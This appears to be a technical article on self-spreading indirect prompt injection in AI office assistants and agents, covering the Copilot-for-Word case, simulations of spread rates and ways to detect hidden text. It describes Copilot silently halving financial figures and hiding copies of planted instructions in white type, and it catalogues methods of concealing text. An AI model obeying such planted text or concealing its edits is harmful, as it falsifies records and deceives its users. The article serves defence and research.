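# Limiting the spread of injected instructions in AI assistants: hidden-text detection, trust labels and marked AI edits

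## How hidden instructions spread from one document to the next

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. An attacker puts instructions into material the model will read, and the model follows them as though its user had typed them. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, an email or a web page rather than from the user. Office assistants are an easy target for indirect injection because they work from other people's documents. For example, an assistant drafting a report might draw on last quarter's figures, a supplier's proposal and a folder of email.

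The same assistants also write documents, so an injection can spread. If the planted text tells the assistant to copy that text into whatever it is writing, the new file can mislead the next assistant that reads it. A carrier is a document, message or memory entry that contains working instructions of this kind. A hop is one passage of the instructions from a carrier, through an assistant, to a new carrier. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published a demonstration of two hops in Microsoft Word. It used ordinary drafting requests and no macros or malware.

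### What happens when an assistant drafts from sources

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It estimates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Anything the model should take into account must be in that sequence, so the application around the model has to assemble the sequence before the model writes anything.

Suppose an employee asks for a quarterly financial report. The application takes the sources the employee attached or searches the employee's files for relevant ones. It converts each source to text, then combines its own standing instructions, the employee's request and the source text into one sequence, which it passes to the model. The context window is all the text the model has available when it answers. When the model has written a draft, the application places it in the document and applies the fonts, headings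 and tables.

A programmer who queries a database can send the command and the data through separate channels, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model receives both through a single channel. The platform can mark the source text, and training can teach the model to give less weight to instructions inside the markers, but the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the lower weight is a learned tendency with exceptions. According to *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), language models reduce several levels of context to similarity between texts. A clerk summarising a letter knows that a demand in the letter is something to report, but a model has only learned statistical patterns for making this distinction.

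A developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a source, because sources contain many instructions that the user wants followed, such as a template's notes on how to fill it in, a style guide, or a colleague's comment asking for last year's exchange rates. An assistant that ignored them all would be safe from this attack but not much use for drafting. The model therefore has to judge whose wishes each passage expresses, and attackers can word their instructions to make that judgment harder.

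### The Copilot for Word case

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant Microsoft sells with Word, Outlook, Excel and Teams. The company counts more than 30 million paid seats, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, gives an everyday example of how the attack could reach a user. An employee downloads a market analysis from a normally trustworthy website that an attacker has compromised, then gives the analysis to Copilot as source material for a financial report.

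In Måløy's demonstration, the planted instructions were in white eight-point type on a white page. Software can extract such hidden text from the file, but a person viewing the file cannot see it. Copilot discards colour and font size when it converts a Word document, so the model received the planted sentences in the same form as the visible ones. In *Hidden instructions in the document*, Topfer (2026) traces every other detail of the attack to this difference between what the model receives and what a person sees.

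The conversion also removes the best evidence that something is wrong, which is the colour of the text. White text on a white page is suspicious whatever it says, but the user can't see it and the model receives it without its colour. Only the conversion step has access to both the words and their colour, and in this case it passed on only the words.

According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026), the hidden text gave Copilot two instructions. The first was to halve every financial figure in the quarterly report it was drafting. The second was to copy the whole hidden text into the report and conceal it there, under the pretext of source tracking and readable formatting. Copilot did both without telling the user, and hid the copy by using white type.

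The halved figures cause the harm in this example, but the copying does not depend on them, so an attacker could attach a different task to the copying instruction. The two also look different to a defender, because the copied instruction is a block of text that nobody requested, whereas a halved figure looks like any other number unless the reader knows the correct one.

Måløy then used the new report as source material for another document, without the attacker's original file, and the instructions worked again. This showed that the copy Copilot wrote could do what the original had done. The instructions were now in a colleague's report on the company's own drive, so the colleague would appear responsible, and a rule against trusting outside files would no longer apply.

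The victim also did not have to attach anything. In one test, the user only asked Copilot for a quarterly financial report, and Copilot found the affected document by searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. TechRadar attributes this to a mode called Work IQ, in which Copilot looks for relevant files without being asked. An employee who saved a supplier's document months ago and forgot about it could set off the attack with a request unrelated to the supplier.

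Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, points out that Måløy did not show a file affecting someone who only received, previewed or opened it. The hidden text has no effect until the file enters an assistant's context window, so a file can pass through many inboxes before it acts on someone who asks for a draft. The comparison with a computer worm, which Måløy and most of the press reports use, is therefore a loose one, because a classic worm spreads between machines unaided, while each hop here needs another person to use Copilot.

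That dependence on ordinary work makes an outbreak hard to reconstruct. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) notes that legitimate employees create and edit all the carriers after the original. The record of who changed which file therefore contains only familiar names. *Microsoft Word Copilot Vulnerability Turns Hidden Prompts Into Self‑Propagating AI Worms* (Cyber Security News) adds that once a user approves Copilot's edits, Word often stops showing them as separate changes. An investigator who later finds a wrong total may not be able to tell easily whether a person mistyped it or Copilot altered it. Smith advises organisations that find a carrier to stop sharing every file derived from it and to restore a known-good version, since deleting the suspicious line leaves the altered figures in place.

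### Two fixes and an open class

Måløy sent his first report to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles the company's vulnerability reports, on 6 March 2026. He included videos, steps to reproduce the attack and the exact text he had used. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and released its first fix on 3 April, as part of a reworked editing mode called Edit with Copilot. On 9 April Måløy verified that his original wording no longer worked there. The same day he got the attack to work again by changing the hidden instructions to manipulate financial figures, and he reported this as a separate case.

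Måløy and Microsoft had agreed to wait 90 days before publication. In June Microsoft asked for more time, and Måløy moved the date to 15 July. On 14 July the company released its second fix, an upgrade of the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the whole chain on GPT-5.6, the newest model then available. According to TechRadar, he offered Microsoft another two weeks. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, and the attack still worked that day.

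"We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher," Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, in a statement that TechRadar reprinted. The company also described a strategy of layered safeguards, which it said it keeps strengthening. In a passage that jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) reproduces, Måløy says Microsoft did block the specific texts he had reported, and that each fix forced him to write new ones. But he says his original report also described the general class of attack, in which instructions in a source document steer Copilot's writing and copy themselves into the result. He says that with altered wording he could still run the complete chain against every fix then in place.

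Both statements can be true if "findings" means the texts that Måløy submitted. But a company that uses Copilot needs protection against the whole class of attacks, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and rewrites the attack until it passes, can simply avoid the wording that Microsoft has blocked. The first fix blocked the old wording but failed the day Måløy checked it, and the second lasted a day. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy appears to have announced a fix for the class between August and early December 2026.

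Microsoft's technical writing is closer to Måløy's position than its press statement is. In guidance that Topfer quotes, the company advises developers to "assume indirect prompt injection will happen" and to design their systems expecting some attacks to succeed. The Next Web reports that Microsoft wrote in June 2026 that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary". Microsoft gives Copilot users less warning. In its transparency document for them, updated on 9 July, it asks them to review responses for mistakes and ungrounded claims, but Topfer found nothing in the section on limitations about source documents that might contain instructions to the assistant.

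Måløy advises customers to treat documents from outside as untrusted when using them with Copilot, to look through any attachment before starting a draft, and to read Copilot's output carefully before sharing or reusing it. Only the last of these clearly helps at the second hop, where the document carrying the injection comes from inside. He says that no step on the customer's side fully solves the problem. TechRadar reports that he also suggests the makers of such assistants add provenance metadata to generated documents, a record inside the file of which sources went into it and what the model edited. An investigator could use this record to trace an injection from a wrong figure back to the file that caused it, though the record would not stop the injection.

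### Why a model cannot vouch for what it reads

Måløy argues that having a language model check a source for attacks before acting on it does not remove the risk, because the model must read the source to check it. Once a passage is in the model's context window, it can influence every token the model produces, including the verdict on whether the passage is hostile. "The content being inspected participates in the act of inspection," as TechRadar quotes him. He compares this to running an unknown program to find out whether it is safe. Adding a second model to watch the first does not solve the problem, because the second must read the same text, and a third would have to watch the second. He calls the result "LLMs all the way down", a phrase repeated by The Next Web, where LLM stands for large language model.

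Måløy's argument seems right about guarantees, but it is less conclusive about how often attacks succeed. A checking model that can return only "pass" or "block" has no document to write into, so an attacker who deceives it only gets the text past the check. The same text must then also deceive the drafting model. Deceiving both is at least as hard as deceiving either, though only measurement can show how much harder, and an adaptive attacker can keep rewriting the text until a version gets past both. The argument is a good reason not to rely entirely on a model's judgement of hostile text, but it doesn't justify leaving such a check out.

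The objection also doesn't apply to checks that never interpret the language. A routine that compares the colour of text with the colour of the page behind it gives the same result whatever the text says, as does one that searches a new draft for long passages identical to a source. These routines are platform measures, which are defences built into the application around the model. Microsoft's second fix instead changed the model itself by bringing in a newer one, and an even newer model proved vulnerable the next day.

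### What the demonstration establishes, and what came before it

Two hops are enough to show that a copied instruction can still work, but they give little evidence of how far one would spread. In practice, people rewrite paragraphs of a report, paste sections into slides and save files in other formats, and any of these steps may remove the hidden text. Measuring how many new carriers (documents containing the instruction) an average carrier produces would need experiments of a different design.

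Måløy withheld the attack text, so outsiders cannot simply repeat his test. Topfer, writing on 3 August, knew of no independent reproduction and noted that the claim about reworded attacks on newer models comes only from Måløy. The underlying behaviour has better support, since Microsoft confirmed it in March. The tests covered Copilot in Word searching OneDrive, and Topfer suggests treating other products as untested rather than safe. Topfer and Smith both say there is no public evidence that anyone has used the technique against a real organisation.

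Self-copying prompts and hidden text had both appeared before Måløy's demonstration. In 2024 the Morris II researchers got prompts to copy themselves between AI email assistants, and they also proposed a guardrail against such copying. Måløy cites their work and claims only that his is among the first public demonstrations in documents, through normal workflows, in a mainstream office suite. Hidden white text is older still. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, mentions that people now put it in job applications, and calls Måløy's the first example he has seen that deliberately copies itself. In August 2025 the security firm Zenity Labs hid instructions in a document in white type one pixel high and used them against ChatGPT's Connectors, which link that assistant to a user's files. Topfer takes this as a sign that the concealment is not unique to Microsoft. Zenity's attack did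 not show whether ChatGPT would have passed the hidden text on.

There is also some evidence of a milder, related attack outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sent the instructions to the visitor's assistant. They were meant to add an entry to its memory that would favour the company in later answers, even after the conversation ended. The researchers counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These prompts did not copy themselves to other users. The companies were ordinary businesses using tools that anyone could download.

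On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-copying injections in its own tests. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red, an internal system that looks for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, found them in simulated environments where AI agents handle email and files. Agents are assistants that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In OpenAI's examples, the agents copied the injection into emails and files they wrote, and the company saw no effect outside the simulation.

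Måløy set out to build a self-copying document. GPT-Red's discovery suggests that a system searching for effective attacks can also arrive at self-copying, so it is less safe to assume that only a few specialists will use the technique. OpenAI's response is to train future models not to reproduce such text. Cross writes that outside commentators want companies to restrict which agents can write and send things.

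Copilot also still attracts interest as a target. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, together named ReLeak, for stealing data through the assistant without a click from the victim.

### Five stages at which a platform can step in

Hidden instructions pass through five stages between the arrival of a document that contains them and the release of a new document that also does. The company that runs the assistant controls something at each stage.

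1. Reading. The application chooses which files to open and converts them to text. In the Word case it let in a file that nobody had attached and threw away the colour that would have exposed the hidden passage. At this stage the application can still compare what a person would see with what the model is about to receive, and it can hold back a file of doubtful origin.

2. Interpreting. The model works through the context window and either treats the planted text as material or obeys it. The platform can mark which passages come from outside. It can also keep trust labels, tags that record how far the origin of each piece of content is trusted, and use them to limit what the assistant may do after reading something doubtful. The limits hold even when the model has been deceived, provided that software outside the model enforces them.

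3. Writing. A draft exists, but the application has not yet put it into the file. For a further hop the instructions must appear in this draft in working form, which makes it a natural place to look for them. A check here need not recognise hostile intent. It can look for a long passage lifted from a source without a request, or for new text in white type. Halved figures are a harder matter, since nothing about them looks odd.

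4. Saving and sharing. The file leaves the session and goes into shared folders and email under an employee's name. Any record of where its content came from has to travel with it, or the next assistant will treat the file as an ordinary internal document. This is where Måløy's provenance metadata would belong. Microsoft (2026) described a related system at the end of November, in which Copilot and the Office programs mark text that AI has created or altered, in support of the European Union's transparency rules. Knowing that AI wrote a passage is useful, though it is less than knowing which files the AI was reading at the time.

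5. Human review. The user looks over the draft and accepts it, and other people read it later. Both Microsoft and Måløy ask customers to do this carefully. How much the review can achieve depends on what the application puts on the screen: whether it lists the sources that Copilot found unasked, shows the old figure beside the new one, and makes white text visible before the user clicks to accept.

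## Measuring the spread and how much a partial defence must remove

Måløy's two hops in Word did not show how many new carriers an average carrier produces. That number determines whether an injection dies out within one team or spreads through a company. In September 2026, researchers published a simulation designed to measure it. They gave simulated people AI assistants, had them share files, planted a carrier and counted the assistants it reached.

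The average number of other assistants that each affected assistant goes on to affect matters to a platform because any defence it builds will miss some injections. If that number is below one, the spread dies out, so a partial defence may be enough. How much it must block depends on how fast the injection spreads without it.

### Thirty-six simulated workplaces and households

The researchers built 36 small worlds, six for each of six settings: healthcare operations, customer support, software engineering, home life, social gatherings and personal productivity. Each world has between three and twelve people, and each person has an assistant with a private memory, a file of notes that it keeps from one task to the next. The people ask their assistants to do ordinary tasks over 10 to 20 time steps, such as reading a colleague's briefing or updating a spreadsheet. The assistants cannot message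 one another. Information passes between them only through files that one assistant writes and another later reads, so the researchers could trace every route.

The assistants ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI assistants. All the assistants in a run used the same model: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's older GPT-OSS-120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model had two runs in each world.

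Each run began with injected instructions in one file and none in any other file or memory. The instructions combined a goal with an order to remember it and write it into later files. Some goals were trivial, such as planting a false belief about the user's favourite soft drink, and others were dangerous, such as repeatedly running software the attacker chose. The researchers had tuned the wording for each model on 12 other worlds and then kept it fixed. The results therefore apply to an attacker who knows which model an office uses but has never seen the office.

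A separate model judged whether the memories and files contained the goal and the copying order, counting paraphrases. A manual audit of its verdicts found no errors. In the figures below, an assistant counts as affected if it took on the goal, even if it did not keep the copying order. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants took on the goal, but only 71% kept both the goal and the copying order.

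### How far the chains ran

An assistant that picks up the goal from the planted file is at hop 1. If that assistant writes the goal into a new file and a colleague's assistant picks up the goal from there, the colleague's assistant is at hop 2. Hop survival, S(h), is the share of runs in which the longest chain reached at least h hops.

| Model | Assistants affected | S(1) | S(2) | S(4) | p | Early R |
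|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 | 1.6 |

The planted file affected at least one assistant in 78–100% of runs, depending on the model. Further spread varied more between models. The injected instructions reached a fourth hop in about three-quarters of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about a quarter with Luna.

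These raw figures understate the depth, because many chains were still going when the simulation ended or no unaffected assistants were left. This happened in 65 of 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs. The researchers corrected for it with a method from medical statistics that accounts for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. After the correction, 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains were still going at hop 7.

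The column headed p gives the per-hop continuation probability, the chance that a chain which has come this far goes one hop further. To estimate it, the researchers divided the number of onward hops by that same number plus the number of chains that had really stopped. If p stays constant, then

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1).

At Luna's 0.71, the number of surviving chains halves every two hops. Halving takes four hops at Kimi-K2.6's 0.84 and would take about 34 at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.98.

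Most of the goals in these runs were harmless preferences or false beliefs. The researchers repeated the experiment with goals that only an attacker would want, such as weakening a security control or falsifying a financial record. Chains got shorter with all four models. S(4) fell from 24% to 8% for Luna, from 44% to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, from 61% to 19% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attack still affected 83% of the GPT-OSS-120B assistants and 91% of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants, only slightly fewer than before.

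### How fast the number of affected assistants grows

Since p depends only on the longest chain in each run, it has the same value whether a chain of eight assistants had no branches or had twenty other assistants branching off it. The reproduction number R, the average number of further assistants that one affected assistant affects, measures this branching.

The small worlds run out of unaffected assistants too quickly to show this well, so the researchers built three larger ones, each with 30 people, up to 60 time steps and three planted files. They ran each model once per world and traced every affected assistant back to the last likely carrier it had read. Assistants affected in the first 15 steps each affected between 1.3 (Luna) and 2.1 (Kimi-K2.6) others on average. By the end, the attack had reached 60–80% of assistants running on Luna and 90–100% of those running on GPT-OSS-120B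 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The longest chain had eight hops.

R later fell below 1 for every model, but only because few clean assistants remained. A company that measured R late in an outbreak could easily mistake this drop for evidence that its defence worked.

The early values are based on only 19 to 30 assistants per model. Kimi-K2.6's value is especially uncertain because one assistant affected 19 others. Without that assistant, the average for the remaining 24 is about 1.4. Excluding it is debatable, because a small share of assistants caused most of the spread. Across the 12 large runs, the most prolific 20% of affected assistants caused 69% of all transmissions, while 53% affected nobody.

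Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, estimate higher values, from 2.0 to 4.2, for a self-copying attack on OpenClaw agents that chat in shared channels. They measured a 40–84% chance, depending on the model, that the attack takes over an agent, makes it run a harmful task and then makes it pass the attack on. They multiplied this chance by an assumed five contacts per agent, so the values are projections. With two contacts, the value for the most resistant model would fall to 0.8.

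### Meeting a carrier, and what happens next

A clean assistant becomes affected if it reads a carrier and then takes on the carrier's goal. The file-sharing simulation measured the chance of each step separately. Depending on the model, between 18% and 55% of reads by clean assistants were of a carrier. After such a read, the assistant took on the goal in 69% of cases with Luna, 76% with Kimi-K2.6, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 100% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The spread was limited mostly because clean assistants read too few carriers.

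Part of the shortage arose because the affected assistants did not copy the goal into everything they wrote. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro put it into 83–86% of their new files, and the other two models did so about half as often. As a result, other assistants encountered fewer files containing the goal.

Platform measures divide the same way. Some make a carrier less likely to work on the assistant that reads it. These include marking outside text as untrusted, stripping hidden text before the model sees it, and screening what the assistant writes to its memory, which the researchers also tried. Others make carriers rarer, such as checking a draft before saving it or showing the user an unrequested paragraph in time to delete it. A trust label that travels with a file can do either, depending on whether the platform uses it to withhold the file or to limit what the assistant does after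 reading it.

A warning in the assistant's standing instructions is the easiest way to make carriers less effective, but the evidence is mixed. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread among AI agents by persuasion, partly in a team of six agents sharing a coding project. A brief warning made the agents almost immune, and the researchers judge the risk real but currently limited. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most specific warning they could find in public use only lowered their attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Their attack writes itself into the agent's own configuration file, where the warning also sits, and the models tended to give both the same authority. A warning seems to work better against ideas that spread by persuasion than against text that already appears among the agent's own rules.

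Some measures barely lower either chance. When Zhang and colleagues stopped agents from running unapproved commands, the harmful part of the attack failed every time. But the agents still stored the injected text about as often as before, and the rate at which they passed it on fell from 76% to 70%. Such a block is well worth having because it prevents the damage, but the text keeps spreading and could still do harm if someone relaxes the block or if it reaches a machine without one.

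*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a security analysis of AI trading systems, puts the trade-off between readers and resistance into a simple formula. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) treats R as the number of readers each carrier has, k, multiplied by the chance c that a reader both obeys the text and passes it on:

R = k × c.

R is the product of the number of readers per carrier and the chance that each reader passes the injection on, so making a model ten times harder to deceive doesn't lower R if each carrier also has ten times as many readers. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in one benchmark, obeyed 10.7% of injections. At that rate, ten readers per carrier would put R just above 1 if every model that obeyed an injection also passed it on. This estimate is pessimistic because some may obey without doing so.

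### The threshold

Suppose a measure removes a share s of all transmissions. Each affected assistant then affects R × (1 − s) others, and growth stops when that product is below 1. Rearranged, the condition is

s > 1 − 1/R.

The measure has to remove 23% of transmissions for Luna's early R of 1.3, 52% for Kimi-K2.6's R of 2.1, and 76% for the highest AgentWorm projection, an R of 4.2. The idea is old in computer security. Kephart and White modelled ordinary computer viruses as epidemics and found that a virus persists only above a threshold set by how often machines make contact and how fast their owners clean them.

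Measures that are each too weak to bring R below 1 can do so together. If R is 2.1, a draft check that stops 40% of transmissions lowers it to 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26, so the injection keeps spreading, though more slowly. A second, independent measure that stops 40% of the remaining transmissions lowers R to 2.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. Together the two measures stop 64% of transmissions, which is enough. If R were 4.2, the same two measures would lower it only to 1.5, and a third such measure would be needed to reach 0.9.

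With an R of 0.76, the spread dies out gradually. Each assistant already affected leads on average to 0.76 more, then 0.76² more and so on, about three in total. If a platform switches its defences on when 100 assistants are affected, it can expect about 300 further cases before the spread ends, or fewer if clean assistants are scarce. With an R of 0.95, it could expect about 1,900.

Nor does an R above 1 make an outbreak certain. Let q be the chance that the spread from a single affected assistant eventually dies out. Each of its k readers either fails to pass the text on, with probability 1 − c, or passes it on and starts a line that itself dies out, with probability c × q. All k readers have to end one way or the other, so q is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

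q = (1 − c + cq)^k.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives an R of 2.1 and an 85% chance of a lasting outbreak for Claude Opus 4.6's rate and 20 readers. The formula assumes that every carrier has the same number of readers, but in the Kimi-K2.6 runs, where R was almost the same, the number of onward transmissions varied enormously between assistants. Including that measured variation in the same kind of calculation lowers the chance to roughly one in three. A company could therefore see two out of three injections die out and still have an R of 2, so a run of harmless incidents is poor evidence that its defences are working.

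A single R can also hide growth caused by spread between groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Agents in a networked group write to shared folders and messages, while agents in a second group are more isolated. Each affected networked agent affects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. Each affected isolated agent affects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the networked group. An administrator who looked at either group alone would see a number well below 1 and be reassured. Together the groups have a growth factor of 1.092 per round, because each keeps reintroducing the compromise to the other.

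If a and d are the within-group numbers, both below 1, and b and c are the numbers for the two crossings, the whole system grows when b × c exceeds (1 − a) × (1 − d). Here the two products are 0.22 and 0.1375, so it grows. Removing 38% of the transmissions in just one direction between the groups would be enough to stop the growth, with no change inside either group. In Matsuoka's own version, controls on all four routes reduce the factor to 0.381. In an office suite, the two groups might be a company's staff and its outside contractors, whose assistants may well run with different settings.

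### Starting with the files that most people read

The threshold is based on the number of transmissions, which are unevenly distributed across assistants. In the large simulated worlds, the three assistants that affected the most others (19, 16 and 12) were each the most widely read in their run. Among assistants with similar workloads, other widely read ones were no easier to deceive than the rest.

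Often a single file was responsible for much of the spread. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant wrote a carrier at step 5 that was still affecting new readers 41 steps later. It affected 14 assistants directly and, counting the cases that followed from those, accounted for 22 of the run's 30 cases. Outbreaks are sustained by exceptional carriers like this one, since carriers that worked typically did so within three steps of being created.

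This is a good reason to screen widely shared files first. The most prolific 20% of affected assistants are the source of 69% of transmissions. If a platform could screen everything those assistants write, it would need to catch about 76% of their transmissions to bring R from 2.1 to below 1, and it could ignore the other 80% of assistants. If R were 1.3, it would need to catch only about a third. A slower and more expensive check is more practical for a template that 400 people use than for every private note.

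The platform cannot know in advance which assistants will spread an injection most, but it does know how many people open each file, and the simulation suggests that this is a decent substitute. A platform would gain less by concentrating its effort if it used a model similar to Luna, where no assistant affected more than three others and the top 20% caused only 49% of transmissions. The gain may be larger in real companies, where some files have far more readers than any in a 30-person simulation. In networks dominated by a few such hubs, the classic threshold falls towards zero, so even a weak injection can persist unless someone deals with the hubs.

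### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 assumes that the two measures fail independently. If both miss the same 60% of attacks, the second adds nothing and R stays at 1.26. To bring R below 1, the second measure has to stop at least 21% of what gets past the first. A platform should measure this share directly, because it can't be calculated from the two separate detection rates. Two language models checking the same text are unlikely to fail independently. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites earlier research on more than 350 models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A language model is more likely to fail independently when it is paired with a routine that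 compares text colours or a rule about where a file came from.

Adaptive attackers are a bigger problem, because they change s. The same analysis cites adaptive attacks that got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. If each of the two 40% measures stops only 10%, R falls only from 2.1 to 1.7, which is still above 1, so the outbreak resumes. A removal rate measured on last year's attacks is at best an upper limit on what the defence will remove when attackers adapt.

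The measured success rate of injections depends greatly on who does the testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the company's automated attacker with human testers on the same injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. The humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and the automated attacker in 84%. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the automated attacks, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of that attacker's direct injections, which is a large improvement but measured against only one attacker.

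The file-sharing simulation gives reason for caution, since it tested Luna, which belongs to the same GPT-5.6 series. The researchers searched for wording that would spread between Luna assistants and had almost no success for some 2,000 trials. The success rate then began to climb, and after 4,002 trials they had a working attack, at a cost of about $199 in model calls. A working attack on GPT-OSS-120B took 109 trials and $1.71. If the researchers had stopped testing Luna halfway, it would have seemed close to immune. They did stop early on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, to save money, and they rightly decline to call it safe.

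When files stay in circulation, a measure that stops 40% of reads may stop less than 40% of transmissions, because people open the same file more than once. If the measure stopped each read independently, an assistant that opened a carrier three times would have a 94% chance of letting it through at least once. Actual reads are not fully independent, and one Luna assistant read six carriers without taking on the goal. Repeat reads barely mattered in the simulation, where 90% of the assistants that caught the goal from another assistant's file did so from the first known carrier they read. They would start to matter once a partial defence stopped many of those first reads. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when agents could try again after a refusal. Allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

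For the same reason, removing a carrier limits the spread more than protecting one of its readers. In one run an assistant read a planted file and resisted it, but the file stayed in place. Three other assistants read it later, and 25 of the run's 28 cases descended from those three. Clearing an affected assistant's memory has the same weakness, since the next carrier it opens can affect it again. In another run a chain restarted after 23 inactive steps from files still in use.

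The simulated users are also more obliging than real ones. They ask for a document, accept whatever comes back and pass it on, without ever deleting an odd paragraph. Real users would sometimes delete one, which should lower R. The large worlds push R the other way by design, because the researchers arranged the sharing so that 65–80% of assistants were within three hops of a planted file. They did this so that outbreaks would neither die at once nor trivially fill the world. The values of 1.3 to 2.1 can therefore help work out what a defence would have to achieve under stated conditions, but they don't estimate R in any actual company. A platform that wants an estimate will have to measure how its own customers share files.

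### Help from outside, and text in plain view

In the main experiment, an affected assistant sent each new file to a server run by the attacker, which returned it with a fresh copy of the full instructions. This restored anything the assistant had garbled or left out. A platform that lets assistants upload files only to approved addresses would stop this version of the attack.

The researchers also tested a version without the server, on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Here they counted an assistant only if it kept both the goal and the copying order. The injection reached an assistant at the first hop in 38% of runs, at the second in 30% and at the third in 12%. It usually faded because assistants that had the instructions in memory left them out of their files. They did so in 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. The surviving copies were mostly intact. The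 researchers did little to tune this version and call its results a lower bound. They report no R for it, though one would have been useful because this version is closer to Måløy's attack on Word, where Copilot did the copying unaided.

Måløy's instructions in the Word case were in white type, but the simulated files were all plain text, in formats such as email, calendar entries and tables of values. Plain text has no font colour, so a detector that looks for white type would have found nothing. The researchers published the injected text for only one of the four models. It is presented as a set of house-style rules, and a person who opened the file would have seen it.

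## Finding text that people cannot see but the assistant reads

When a file contains hidden text, software extracts more text from it than the file displays. A platform can check for this extra text when it opens a source, before the model reads anything.

Let E be the text that the application extracts from a file, and V the text that a person sees on opening it. The hidden text H is whatever appears in E but not in V:

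H = E \ V.

Both E and V depend on the software. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) put text outside the outermost page boundary of a PDF. A common extraction program, pdftotext, didn't return the text, but ChatGPT could read it. A scanner built on pdftotext would have missed it, so a platform has to run its check on exactly the text its assistant will receive. V varies too, because PDF viewers sometimes draw the same page differently.

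The check also has to run before the application converts the file to plain text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that most defences run only afterwards.

### Ways to hide text

The simplest way to hide text is to make it the same colour as the page, often in very small type. In July 2026 a man suing a surgical practice in Connecticut scattered a message to AI models through a court filing in white three-point type. According to Search Engine Journal, the court noticed that his pages had more white space than usual, and the judge sanctioned him in August.

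File formats also have built-in ways to hide text. Word has a Hidden attribute that hides text whatever its colour. A PDF can contain switched-off layers, and it has a rendering mode that draws letters with neither outline nor fill. Web pages have several equivalent style settings. An author can also place text beyond the edge of the page, behind a picture or inside a frame of zero size.

Some characters have no visible shape. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many that only control layout or join other characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a table file. It found that 130 were invisible, though other programs may display some of them.

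Another Unicode range, the Tags block, duplicates ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation as characters that almost no font draws. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that several leading models read these characters as normal text and follow instructions written in them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tests five models on Tags and on a code made of zero-width characters, cites an earlier attack that used Tags to pass hidden instructions to Microsoft Copilot. Invisible characters need no formatting, so they also work in plain-text files.

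Metadata, such as a document's title field or the comments in a web page's code, can also hold instructions, but these matter only if the application extracts them. Attackers can also hide instructions with an altered font. A font links each character code to a shape, and an attacker can supply one with the wrong links, so that the page shows one sentence and the extracted text contains another. This is harder to notice because the type can be black, eleven points high and in the middle of the page.

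### Checking formatting against rules

A rule-based detector goes through a file piece by piece, reads the formatting of each stretch of text and compares it with fixed limits.

For colour, the usual measure is the contrast ratio from the web accessibility guidelines:

C = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05).

L₁ is the luminance (relative brightness) of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Each luminance is a weighted sum of red, green and blue light:

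L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B.

R, G and B are the stored colour values converted to light intensity, and they also run from 0 to 1. The contrast ratio is 21 for black on white and 1 for white on white.

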